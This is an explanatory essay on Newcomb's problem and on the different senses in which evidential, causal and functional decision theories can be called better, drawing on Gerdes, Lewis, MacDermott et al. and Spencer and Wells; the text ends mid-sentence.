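# What it means for one decision theory to be better than another

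## Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives examples ranging from a choice between a bus and a taxi to a powerful person's choice about whether to pursue far-reaching social change. A particular decision theory is a general rule that specifies which of the available options an agent should take, given the agent's beliefs and desires.

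The two standard decision theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), give the same answer for nearly every decision people make in ordinary life. They give different answers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle with two boxes and a predictor. That disagreement has lasted for more than fifty years. It is hard to say even what would settle it, because calling one theory better than another means comparing what happens under each, and the two theories make comparisons differently.

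### Expected utility

The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. The orthodox advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying, and −2 for failing without studying. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

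She might instead have reasoned that she does better not to study, whether she passes or fails. If she is going to pass, she gets 5 by not studying and 1 by studying; if she is going to fail, she gets −2 by not studying and −8 by studying. Decision theorists say that one act *dominates* another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and dominance usually looks like a conclusive reason to choose an act. Here it misleads her, because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Dominance is a reliable guide only when the states do not depend on the act, and EDT and CDT differ over what "depend" means.

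### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought up the problem around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it at a party from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which made it famous.

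An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent knows all this, cares only about the money, and cannot now affect what the predictor did.

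| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The percentage is a later addition. In Nozick's version, both boxes are opaque and the agent simply has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

The bottom row of the table is $1,000 better in each column, so two-boxing dominates. Yet an agent can expect to find a million dollars in the opaque box if they take only that box, and nothing in it if they take both. Nozick reported that almost all the friends and students he tried the problem on found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over which answer was right. When Martin Gardner put the problem to the readers of *Scientific American* in 1973, the readers who replied favoured one box by 5 to 2.

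### Evidential decision theory

EDT goes back to Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). It weights each outcome by its ordinary conditional probability, the probability of a state S given that the agent performs act A:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Here u is the utility of an outcome, and the sum runs over all the states. Each dollar counts as one unit of utility. The probability that the million is there is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing.

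V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

By this formula, one-boxing has a much higher value than two-boxing, so the agent should take one box. The same holds if the predictor is far less accurate than 99%, as long as it is slightly better than chance. With accuracy *q*, one-boxing has the value 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing has the value 1,000,000(1 − *q*) + 1,000, so one-boxing has the higher value whenever *q* is greater than 0.5005.

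EDT needs the probability of the forecast given the choice. Schmidtz and Wright, following Isaac Levi, warn that "right 90% of the time" could instead mean that 90% of the people forecast to take one box do take one, which is the probability of the choice given the forecast. The two probabilities can differ widely. Slate gives the example of a predictor who forecasts one-boxing for everybody. With Gardner's correspondents as the players, this predictor would be right about 71% of the time. But the million would be in the box whatever the player chose, so EDT would favour taking both boxes, $1,001,000 against $1,000,000. The standard figures require the predictor to correctly predict 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

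V measures how good it would be to learn that one had performed the act. An agent who follows EDT therefore chooses the act that would be the best news. Learning that one has taken a single box is excellent news, because it means that the million is almost certainly there.

### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theorists think it is a mistake to choose an action because it would be good news. Robert Stalnaker argued this in *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980), which he wrote in May 1972, shortly after he came across Nozick's puzzle. An action can be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it at all, and he wrote that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to act. Someone who acts for that reason is tampering with the evidence while knowing that the facts will stay the same. Stalnaker proposed a different weight for each state S, namely the probability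 that S *would* obtain if the agent *were* to do action A.

U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would obtain) × u(A and S)

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print. They introduced the letters V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants, and argued that U is the genuine expected utility. CDT is the rule that the agent should choose the act with the highest U. CDT also has other formulations, some of which replace conditionals with plain probabilities for whatever lies outside the agent's influence. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, notes that all the formulations lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

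To apply the formula, let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Neither act can put it there or take it away. So the probability that it would be there if the agent took one box is *p*, and the probability that it would be there if the agent took both is also *p*.

U(one box) = *p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 1,000,000*p*

U(both boxes) = *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

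Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead of one-boxing. The difference does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, and Briggs observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* that it does not depend on *p*, the probability the agent starts with, either.

Nozick gave a case that makes this way of thinking attractive even to people who would leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not. The disease is genetically linked to a liking for academic life. Joe would rather be an academic, but becoming an athlete would be some evidence that he is Tom's son and in no danger. Schmidtz and Wright report that Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for this reason, since no career can change who Joe's father is. Jeffrey himself, in *Decision*, describes Newcomb problems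 as ones in which the agent sees acts as "mere symptoms" of conditions the agent would promote or prevent if possible.

Defenders of EDT have an answer to cases like Joe's. Joe already knows that he wants to be an academic. If the gene works through that wish, the wish is already evidence that he has the gene, and choosing the career adds no further evidence. V and U then agree, and Joe can go to graduate school. Schwarz's chapter sets out this reply, the "tickle defence", for a parallel case about smoking and a cancer gene. The reply is good where it applies, but it is weaker for Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the choice is strong evidence about the box.

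### Two ways to read "if"

Both formulas depend on what happens if the agent takes one box, but "if" has a different meaning in each. Ordinary English has both meanings, as in a well-known pair of sentences about John F. Kennedy's assassination that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody certainly killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows, because Oswald acted alone. To judge the first sentence, one adds a supposition to everything one believes about the actual world and works out what must then be true. To judge the second, one imagines a world in which events went differently.

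A sentence of the second kind is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would be the case if something were different. The term is slightly misleading because the "if" part may turn out to be true. An agent who is still deliberating considers a counterfactual for every option, then makes one of the "if" parts true by choosing. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, use the word for any proposition of the form "If I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen".

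Suppose an agent is about to take both boxes, and the opaque one is empty. Before looking, the agent can reasonably believe "If I take one box, the million is there", because the predictor is nearly always right. But "If I were to take one box, the million would be there" is false, at least on the causal theorist's reading, where only the act changes and the past stays the same, so the box would still be empty. EDT weights outcomes using the first kind of conditional, and CDT uses the second.

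The same disagreement determines which columns each theory allows in a decision table. Schmidtz and Wright redraw the problem with the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. An evidentialist can accept this table because the predictor has a 99% chance of being correct whichever act the agent performs. A causal theorist will object that the columns depend on the act, since the forecast has already been made and the agent's choice makes it correct or mistaken. The agent cannot influence the columns of the original table, but their probabilities vary with the agent's act. Each side therefore thinks that the other has repeated the student's mistake about the exam.

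### Two formulas and no referee

If the agent is sure of taking both boxes, *p* is 0.01, and CDT and EDT both value two-boxing at $11,000. They differ on the value of one-boxing, which is $990,000 on EDT but only $10,000 on CDT, because an agent who changed course at the last moment would still face a box that is very probably empty. Stalnaker accepted this consequence. He wrote that someone who has taken both boxes should bet that the million is missing, and that if they had taken only one, it would have been rational to bet that it was there. He saw no reason for regret in that, since a different choice would have changed only the fair odds.

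People's reactions to the problem do not settle the question either. Nozick pointed out that even resolute two-boxers will take one box if the clear one holds only $1, and that nearly all one-boxers will take both if it holds $900,000. He inferred that nobody is wholly confident in either argument, and came to think that both deserve some weight. Neither formula's recommendation changes with these amounts. U is still $1 higher for taking both boxes when the clear one holds $1, and V is still higher for taking one box when the clear one holds $900,000, by $990,000 to $910,000.

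So each theory's choices always rank at least as high as the other's when ranked by its own formula, V for EDT and U for CDT. More elaborate arguments tend to run into the same difficulty. Schwarz shows that, on Jeffrey's account of desirability, agents who follow EDT always choose an act at least as desirable as any alternative. Andrew Bacon has shown that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, which he takes to be the basic quantity for guiding action. A committed opponent can accept either proof but reject the measure of value it uses. A further theory, such as functional decision theory (FDT), which says that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of the rule the agent computes, only adds another formula for ranking choices.

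Ranking the theories requires a standard that none of these formulas supplies. An obvious candidate is whether a theory's recommendations lead to better outcomes for the agent, but "lead to" is ambiguous in the same way as "if". Peter Gerdes argues in *Decision Theory Anti-realism* that any comparison of decision theories involves some kind of counterfactual question, and that there are several ways to make "better" precise, which do not all favour the same theory.

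## Eight ways to ask which theory is better

Suppose someone has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. Floating Decision Theory agrees with CDT in every other situation, but here it recommends floating to the ground. Anyone would rather float than fall, but the theory deserves no credit for this advice because nobody in that position can follow it. Gerdes invented the example in *Decision Theory Anti-realism* to raise a doubt about Newcomb's problem. A physical agent does what its makeup and the laws of nature lead it to do, which is why the predictor can forecast its choice. If the predictor never errs, an agent who is going to take both boxes cannot take only one, just as the falling person cannot float.

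A reader replied that a decision theory only has to handle the options an agent really has, and that floating would be the right choice for somebody who suddenly remembered they were wearing flying boots. This is a fair defence of ranking options, but it gives no way to score a recommendation that a particular agent was never going to follow. Scoring it requires supposing that something had gone differently, or looking at other agents who did follow it. Gerdes lists eight ways to do this, and infers from their conflicting results that no decision theory is best outright.

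### The chain from maker to payoff

The eight questions concern different points in the history of a choice.

```
maker ──> makeup ──> prediction ──> payoff
            │                         ^
            └───────> act ────────────┘
```

The maker is a programmer or, for a person, whatever produced that person's mind. The makeup is the physical state or program that produces the agent's choices, including its habits and any decision theory it holds. The predictor reads the makeup, predicts the act, and fills the opaque box accordingly. Later the makeup produces the act, which has no causal effect on the prediction. The act and the prediction together determine the payoff.

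Gerdes names a winner for only two of the questions, those about a last-moment miracle and how actual choosers fare. The other verdicts below follow from the standard figures, assuming agents do what their theory recommends.

The miracle overrides the agent's programming, or the laws of physics, at the moment of choice. By then the predictor has already read the agent's makeup, so the contents of the boxes don't change. An agent built to one-box collects $990,000 on average. If a miracle makes this agent take both boxes, the average rises to 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $991,000. An agent built to two-box averages $11,000, and a miracle that makes it take one box lowers this to $10,000. In both cases, taking both boxes, as CDT recommends, pays $1,000 more.

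We can also compare how actual agents fare, without supposing any change to the world. Those who choose one box average $990,000 and those who choose two average $11,000, so EDT does better. Gerdes regards this as more or less the definition of EDT. The two groups already differed in makeup when the predictor examined them, and the predictor responded to that difference. We can instead group actual agents by the theory they have adopted. If everyone follows their theory, the groups and averages are the same.

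The miracle can also be placed earlier, at the time when the agent acquires its makeup. The predictor then reads the altered makeup, so the prediction changes along with the act. Gerdes gives one version in which the agent makes the choices that a theory favours, whatever its reasoning, and another in which the agent applies the theory. In both, a makeup that leads to one-boxing brings in $979,000 more on average than one that leads to two-boxing, so EDT does better. According to *Why one-box?*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, two-boxers can agree that a one-boxer is the best type of agent to be, and that the best theory to follow recommends one-boxing whenever the prediction has not yet been made.

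An agent may be inclined towards a theory it has not yet considered, and Gerdes asks which inclination serves agents better. The inclination is part of the agent's makeup, so the predictor can take account of it, but it affects the choice only if the agent reflects. Suppose half the agents with each inclination never think about decision theory and take both boxes. Those inclined towards EDT then average 0.5 × 990,000 + 0.5 × 11,000 = $500,500, and those inclined towards CDT average $11,000.

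Two questions remain, both about programmers. One is whether programmers who code their agents to prefer a certain choice produce agents that do better. The code is the agent's makeup, so agents with one-boxing code earn $990,000 and agents with two-boxing code earn $11,000. The other is about the theory the programmers themselves hold, and the answer depends on how they use it. If they install it in their agents, believers in EDT produce one-boxers and believers in CDT produce two-boxers. But a believer in CDT who uses the theory to decide what code to write will notice that the predictor has not yet read the code. Writing one-boxing code would *cause* the predictor to fill the box, so CDT assigns it an expected utility of 990,000, against 11,000 for two-boxing code. EDT gives the same figures, so programmers who use either theory this way build one-boxers, and the theories tie.

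CDT gives a programmer no such reason once the predictor has taken its reading. A comment on *Can you control the past* describes the same limit for CDT agents who revise their own decision theory. They will one-box if the predictor bases its forecast on them after the revision, but will still two-box if it made the forecast earlier, even if it could foresee the result of the revision.

| Question | What changes or differs | Before or after the predictor's reading | Winner in Newcomb's problem |
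|---|---|---|---|
| Override at the moment of choice | The act | After | CDT, by $1,000 |
| How actual agents who choose each way fare | Nothing changes; agents differ in what they choose | The underlying difference in makeup comes before | EDT, by $979,000 |
| How actual adopters fare | Nothing changes; agents differ in the theory they hold | Before | EDT, if adopters follow their theory |
| Override of the makeup, so that choices agree with a theory | The makeup | Before | EDT, by $979,000 |
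| Override of the makeup, so that the agent applies a theory | The makeup | Before | EDT, if the agent applies it correctly |
| Inclination to adopt a theory on reflection | Part of the makeup | Before | EDT, if at least some agents reflect |
| Programmers who code for a certain choice | The code | Before | EDT, by $979,000 |
| Programmers who hold a theory | The maker's theory | Before | EDT if they install it; a tie if they apply it to programming |

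"Before" in the table has to mean more than earlier in time, because changing the agent's makeup affects the prediction only if it affects what the predictor reads. A reader of *Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"*, a LessWrong post about causal models, imagined a predictor who looks only at the colour of a dot on the agent's forehead. Everyone with a red dot so far has had a mental dysfunction that makes them answer "one box" to every query, while everyone with a blue dot has had a working brain and taken both boxes.

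In that population, actual one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and actual two-boxers with $1,000. Suppose a miracle had given one of the blue-dotted people a one-boxer's mind from the start but left the dot blue. That person would take one box and find it empty. So comparing actual choosers still favours one-boxing, but overriding a person's makeup now favours two-boxing. In the standard problem, both methods favour one-boxing.

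### Choosing as a theory recommends and adopting it

People who accept a theory do not always act on it. Suppose that 30% of CDT's adopters take one box from habit, and that the predictor accounts for habit and so forecasts them as accurately as everyone else. CDT's adopters then average 0.3 × 990,000 + 0.7 × 11,000 = $304,700. The act CDT recommends still averages only $11,000. The adopters' average is $293,700 higher because some of them do not follow the theory.

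In general, if a fraction *f* of a theory's adopters take one box, their average is $11,000 + $979,000*f*. The theory's recommendation affects this average only by influencing *f*. A ranking by adoption can therefore reverse a ranking by choice. If 80% of CDT's adopters one-boxed from habit, while only 60% of EDT's adopters managed to leave the $1,000 behind, CDT's adopters would average $794,200 and EDT's $598,400. Within each group, one-boxers would still average $979,000 more than two-boxers. The two versions of the miracle that alters the makeup can give different results in the same way, since an agent who applies EDT clumsily may fail to make the choice that EDT favours.

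Gerdes suggests separating the questions further with demons who punish agents for applying a particular theory, or for having programmers who adopted it. Suppose a demon fills the opaque box if it judges that the agent holds CDT and leaves it empty if it judges that the agent holds EDT. The demon is right 99% of the time and ignores what the agent will choose. Agents know which theory they hold, so their choice gives them no further evidence about the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. CDT's adopters average $991,000 and EDT's average $11,000, even though both groups take both boxes.

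The 30% of CDT's adopters who one-box from habit lose only $1,000 each, which lowers the average for CDT's adopters by $300, to $990,700. A demon with the opposite preference would put EDT's adopters equally far ahead. Neither demon affects the comparison that overrides only the act, because both theories recommend the same act and the contents of the box stay fixed.

The same kind of example can be built around the theory an agent's programmer held. If a demon rewards agents whose programmers held EDT and punishes those whose programmers held CDT, two agents with identical two-boxing code will average $991,000 if the programmer held EDT and $11,000 if the programmer held CDT. The programmers' theories explain this difference, since the code is the same.

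### Overlaps in the list

One of Gerdes's readers complained that the override at the moment of choice is not obviously different from the override that makes an agent apply a theory from the start. The two hardly differ in ordinary decisions. For the student with an exam, it makes little difference whether a miracle makes her study tonight or gave her long ago the kind of mind that would study tonight, as long as nothing else in her life depended on having that kind of mind. But in Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box depend on what kind of mind the agent has. CDT does better by $1,000 if the miracle happens at the moment of choice, while EDT does better by $979,000 if it happens early.

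The same reader also thought that the late miracle differs from the early miracle judged by choices in the way that adopting a theory differs from choosing as it recommends. This makes sense if a miracle that has the agent choose "in the manner prescribed by" a theory makes the agent adopt the theory, rather than just perform the act. Gerdes's wording allows either reading. When the change happens is a separate question from whether it changes a choice or a theory. The list has one version for choices and another for theories when the miracle alters the agent's makeup, but only one version when the miracle happens at the moment of choice.

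Other pairs of questions on the list differ even less. A miracle that gives an agent one-boxing code produces the same agent as a programmer who writes that code. Only a demon who investigates where the code came from could treat the two cases differently. Two questions on the list can have different answers only if something in the decision problem responds to the difference between them.

The reader objected mainly to the notion of an "outcome", on which all eight questions rely. Suppose someone buys a sedan for $10,000, trades it and $5 for a motorcycle, trades the motorcycle and another $5 for a sports car, and then sells the sports car for $9,995, ending up $15 poorer. These trades look irrational, unless the person enjoyed driving the different vehicles. Agents can also care about how they make decisions, such as how risky or complicated the method is, so a theory that is best for one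 such agent may not be best for another. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty by stipulating that the agent cares only about the money.

### Where decision theories intervene

Philosophers and computer scientists have sorted decision theories themselves by a similar method. They use causal models, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and ask where the agent's choice enters the model. An intervention sets a variable from outside and removes the arrows leading into it.

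The textbook chapter *Intervention* draws on Kenny Easwaran's classification of Newcomb problems, which divides the agent's side of the chain into finer stages. Physiology influences character, and character influences behaviour. In a Newcomb problem, one of the earlier stages also influences the state of the world that the agent is uncertain about. The chapter distinguishes theories by their "locus of choice". CDT places it at behaviour, the last stage, while FDT places it as far upstream as the evaluation goes, for example at character. EDT involves no intervention and treats the act as evidence about everything upstream of it.

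*Intervention* also formulates a principle, the "unity of rationality", that would make the verdicts on the different stages agree. It holds that an act is rational if and only if it is rational to plan it, rational to have the character that leads to such plans, and so on. Anyone who accepts this should take one box, since a one-boxer's character is more profitable. Without the principle, one can consistently hold that it is rational to develop a one-boxer's character and then rational to take both boxes when the time comes to choose.

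MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, turn the idea of different points of intervention into formulas. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem needs an extra variable for the agent's predisposition, to explain why the act and the prediction agree. A *mechanised* graph instead gives every variable a mechanism, a further variable that sets its probabilities given its causes. The mechanism of the act is the agent's decision rule. An arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because the forecast depends on the rule. Three theories then correspond to three calculations of an expected payoff:

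EDT: E[payoff | act, observations]

CDT: E[payoff | do(act), observations]

FDT: E[payoff | do(decision rule)]

Here E means expected value, the bar means "given", and "do" marks an intervention. In the standard problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing. Under EDT's formula, taking one box is evidence about the decision rule, and hence about the prediction, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. CDT's intervention cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act is no evidence about the prediction, and two-boxing has the higher expected value by $1,000. An intervention on the rule changes both the act and the prediction, and one-boxing then has the higher expected value by $979,000.

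These calculations closely match three of the questions on Gerdes's list. CDT's formula corresponds to the override at the moment of choice, EDT's to the comparison of actual choosers, and an intervention on the decision rule to the override of the makeup. As expected, then, CDT wins the first comparison and EDT the second. None of the formulas has a variable for the theory an agent holds. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) adds one and scores theories by the results of enforcing them across a population.

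MacDermott and colleagues also describe how to estimate the quantities. For EDT, it is enough to observe similar agents facing the same problem and record their choices and outcomes. For CDT, one needs a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns acts to agents and the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. To learn the effect of a decision rule, the experimenter would randomly assign rules instead of acts.

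Even a precise instruction to change an agent's decision rule can leave open which copies of the rule change. Suppose that an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. We could imagine a physical change to how the agent's own copy of the code compiles, which would leave the twin's copy as it was, or a change to how the code compiles wherever it exists, which would change the twin too. MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of change logical. They classify theories by which kind of dependence they use and by whether they are "updateless", meaning that they evaluate whole decision rules without taking the agent's current observations into account. They illustrate the effect of updatelessness with a version of Newcomb's problem in which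 both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put in the million only if it forecast that the agent would take one box on seeing the money there.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT that takes observations into account | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
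| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT and FDT both intervene on the decision rule. They give the same answer about the boxes because the predictor reads that rule, but different answers about the twin because only FDT treats the twin's choice as depending on the agent's rule. *Why Pearl helps reduce "could" and "would"* makes a similar distinction between agents who imagine different "innards" for themselves and agents who imagine a different output for the algorithm they run. Physical interventions have the advantage that an experimenter could, in principle, carry them out. Nobody can yet describe an experiment that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention, and MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT agents have no known way to learn what their own formula requires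 them to know.

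## Changing only the act

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by James Joyce that has no boxes. On Monday, as you walk to the bank, a rich and brilliant psychologist stops you and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. You may take it or refuse it. The Friday before, he predicted what you would do. If he thought you would refuse, he deposited $1,000,000 in your bank account that day. If he thought you would accept, he deposited nothing.

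The payoffs are the same as before, with accepting the bill in place of two-boxing. But it is harder to feel that refusing the bill could do any good, because the balance has been fixed since Friday. Howard Sobel, whose earlier version Joyce adapted, thought the boxes confuse people in ways that make one-boxing look better than it is.

The case for judging a theory only by the act it recommends starts from what you can still affect as you stand on the pavement. You control whether you take the bill, but nothing about Friday. If the point of deciding is to make things go better, a choice deserves credit only for what it causes, and refusing the bill causes you to lose $1,000. You know without asking that a clerk who could see your balance would tell you to take the money, whatever the balance was. Causal theorists can say all this while granting, as Schwarz does in *On Functional Decision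 Theory*, that most of the people who choose rationally here leave with only $1,000.

Greene compares the question to a drug trial, in which the researcher chooses which variable to vary and controls for the rest. If the variable is the act, the deposit is held fixed, and everyone who accepts the bill ends up with $1,000 more than they would have had by refusing. Greene prefers to vary the agent's decision theory, but he accepts this result for acts.

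### Dependency hypotheses

David Lewis turned this way of judging acts into a formula in 1981. Its basic element is the dependency hypothesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as a maximally specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on the agent's present acts. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) explains that in simple cases a dependency hypothesis can be a list of counterfactuals, one for each option, giving the outcome that option would bring about.

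Each of the two acts has two possible payoffs, which makes four possible lists.

| Dependency hypothesis | One box would yield | Both boxes would yield | Gain from taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opaque box is empty whatever you do | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The million is there whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Taking one box would put the million there | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | −$999,000 |
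| Taking both boxes would put the million there | $0 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |

The agent next divides their confidence among the hypotheses. Newcomb's problem stipulates that the agent knows the choice cannot affect the contents, so the last two rows get a probability of zero. The value of an act is then its average utility across the hypotheses:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(the outcome A would have if K is true)

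The formula weights each hypothesis K by P(K), not by the probability of K given the act. The weights are therefore the same for every act, which is how the formula keeps the past fixed. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 under either hypothesis, so the expected gain is $1,000 however the agent divides their confidence between the two.

The stipulation matters. Suppose the agent gave a probability *x* to the third row, on which the choice affects the past and fills the box, and still gave zero to the fourth. The expected gain from taking both boxes would be 1,000(1 − *x*) − 999,000*x*, or 1,000 − 1,000,000*x*, which is negative when *x* is above one in a thousand. A causal decision theorist who gives backward causation even slightly more probability than that should therefore take one box.

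Lewis also allowed for options whose outcomes are a matter of chance. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines paying $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps it is neither true that the coin would land heads if you took the bet nor true that it would land tails. Both counterfactuals then have a probability of zero, so Stalnaker's formula values the bet at zero, the same as declining it. Lewis's hypotheses instead give the *chance* each outcome would have, so with a fair coin the bet has an expected loss of $99.50.

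### Miracles and interventions

If an agent whose makeup leads to two-boxing is to take one box instead, something besides the act must be different. Philosophers usually model this difference in one of two ways.

Lewis's model is a small miracle. In reasoning about what would happen if the present were different, Lewis (1979) observed, we often take it for granted that the past would be just as it actually is. If the laws of nature lead from that past to two-boxing, then one-boxing from the same past requires a breach of those laws. Lewis kept the breach as small and late as possible. We are to imagine a world that matches ours until just before the choice, when a few extra neurons fire, contrary to our laws, and tip the agent the other way. From then on events follow the actual laws again. The forecast and the contents of the box stay the same. (An agent who knows that the past and the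 laws rule out an act makes trouble for this picture.)

The other model comes from causal modelling. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern illustrates it with a world where a gene causes both lung cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless.

```
intervention ──> smoking <── gene ──> lung cancer
```

In 1994 Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed treating the agent's option as an intervention on smoking, rather than as smoking itself. The intervention is an extra cause that settles whether the agent smokes and has no causes in the model. Under the causal Markov condition, a standard axiom of causal modelling, two variables can be correlated only if one causes the other, if they share a cause, or if they share an effect whose value is already known. The intervention and the gene share an effect, smoking, but an agent who is still deciding does not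 know its value. Intervening to smoke is therefore no evidence of having the gene, or of getting cancer.

Meek and Glymour's agent can follow EDT's rule exactly, choosing the option that is evidence for the best outcome, and will still smoke. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's makeup takes the place of the gene and the forecast takes the place of the cancer. The million is equally probable whether the agent intervenes to take one box or both, so two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more.

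An evidential decision theorist can object that nobody chooses from outside their own makeup. The intervention is an idealisation, and the predictor in the story succeeds because real choices depend on the chooser's makeup. Comparing the two models, Gallow notes that Lewis thought he was using counterfactuals in their standard English sense, whereas interventionists stipulate that everything except the choice and its effects stays as it is. Interventionists at least state this assumption openly, and Stern reports that Christopher Hitchcock recommends causal models partly because they make explicit what question a decision theorist is asking.

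Holding the past fixed does not settle every case, because an agent may already know something about the future. In another of Stern's examples, smoking does cause cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. You enjoy smoking, and an oracle has shown you a future medical test in which your lungs are black. On Sobel's version of CDT, you have a reason not to smoke, since smoking would raise the chance of cancer. On Lewis's version, you should smoke, roughly because your lungs will be black whether or not you do. Both versions change only the act and hold the past fixed, but they differ over whether to hold the test result fixed too.

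### Whether CDT wins by definition

If acts are scored by U, the quantity CDT maximizes, CDT wins automatically. Every theory wins when acts are scored by its own formula, so this comparison can't test which theory is better.

We can also score an override at the moment of choice by the money the agent would actually end up with, and CDT can lose on this score. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe three closed boxes, of which the agent may take one. The middle box contains $9. One of the others contains $10 and the other nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. CDT recommends the middle box, because it is worth $9 and each of the others has an expected value of $5. If the $10 is in the right-hand box, an override that moved the agent's hand to that box would leave the agent $1 better off. Nobody blames CDT for this, because the agent could not have known where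 the $10 was.

In Newcomb's problem the agent does not know how much either act would yield, but does know that two-boxing would yield $1,000 more. This difference is in dollars and does not depend on any formula for U. An opponent can, however, refuse to keep the contents of the box the same while changing the act.

### Spencer and Wells's argument for two boxes

The usual argument for two-boxing relies on a dominance principle. Dominance misleads when the act affects the states, as in the example of the student with an exam, so causal theorists restrict the principle to states that the agent knows they cannot influence. One option *causally dominates* another if it does better in every such state, and the restricted principle forbids choosing a causally dominated option.

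Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they think the restricted principle is also false. They begin with a case against CDT itself. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has put $100 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take A, $100 in box A if it predicted B, and $50 in each if it predicted the envelope. The boxes always contain $100 in total, so their causal expected values add up to $100 and at least one of them is $50 or more, which means CDT never recommends the envelope. Yet an agent who takes a box should expect to find it empty, and Spencer and Wells hold that a rational agent takes the $40.

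A second case turns this into a counterexample to the dominance principle. An agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and $100 lies behind whichever button the predictor thought the agent would not press. Using the right hand earns a $5 bonus. But the predictor scans only half of the agent's brain, and correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses but only 50% of left-handed ones. Wherever the money is, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, so both left-handed options are causally dominated. Yet right-handed pressers average 0.1 × 100 + 5 = $15, while left-handed pressers average 0.5 × 100 = $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that a rational agent uses the left hand.

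This sounds like the reasoning of a one-boxer. They reply that one-boxers get rich because they choose in rooms that already contain more money, whereas every room with these buttons contains $105. They put more weight on a difference in what the agent can know. In Newcomb's problem, someone confident of taking both boxes can also be confident that this is the better act. But an agent who is confident of pressing the white button with the right hand will also be confident that the money is behind the black one, and so can maximise causal expected value only by accident.

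They call what the second agent lacks *stable access*. An agent has stable access to a quantity if there is an option that the agent is in a position to know maximises it, and would still be in a position to know this on the supposition of choosing that option. Their replacement for the dominance argument uses the actual value of an option, meaning the value of the outcome that would result from it:

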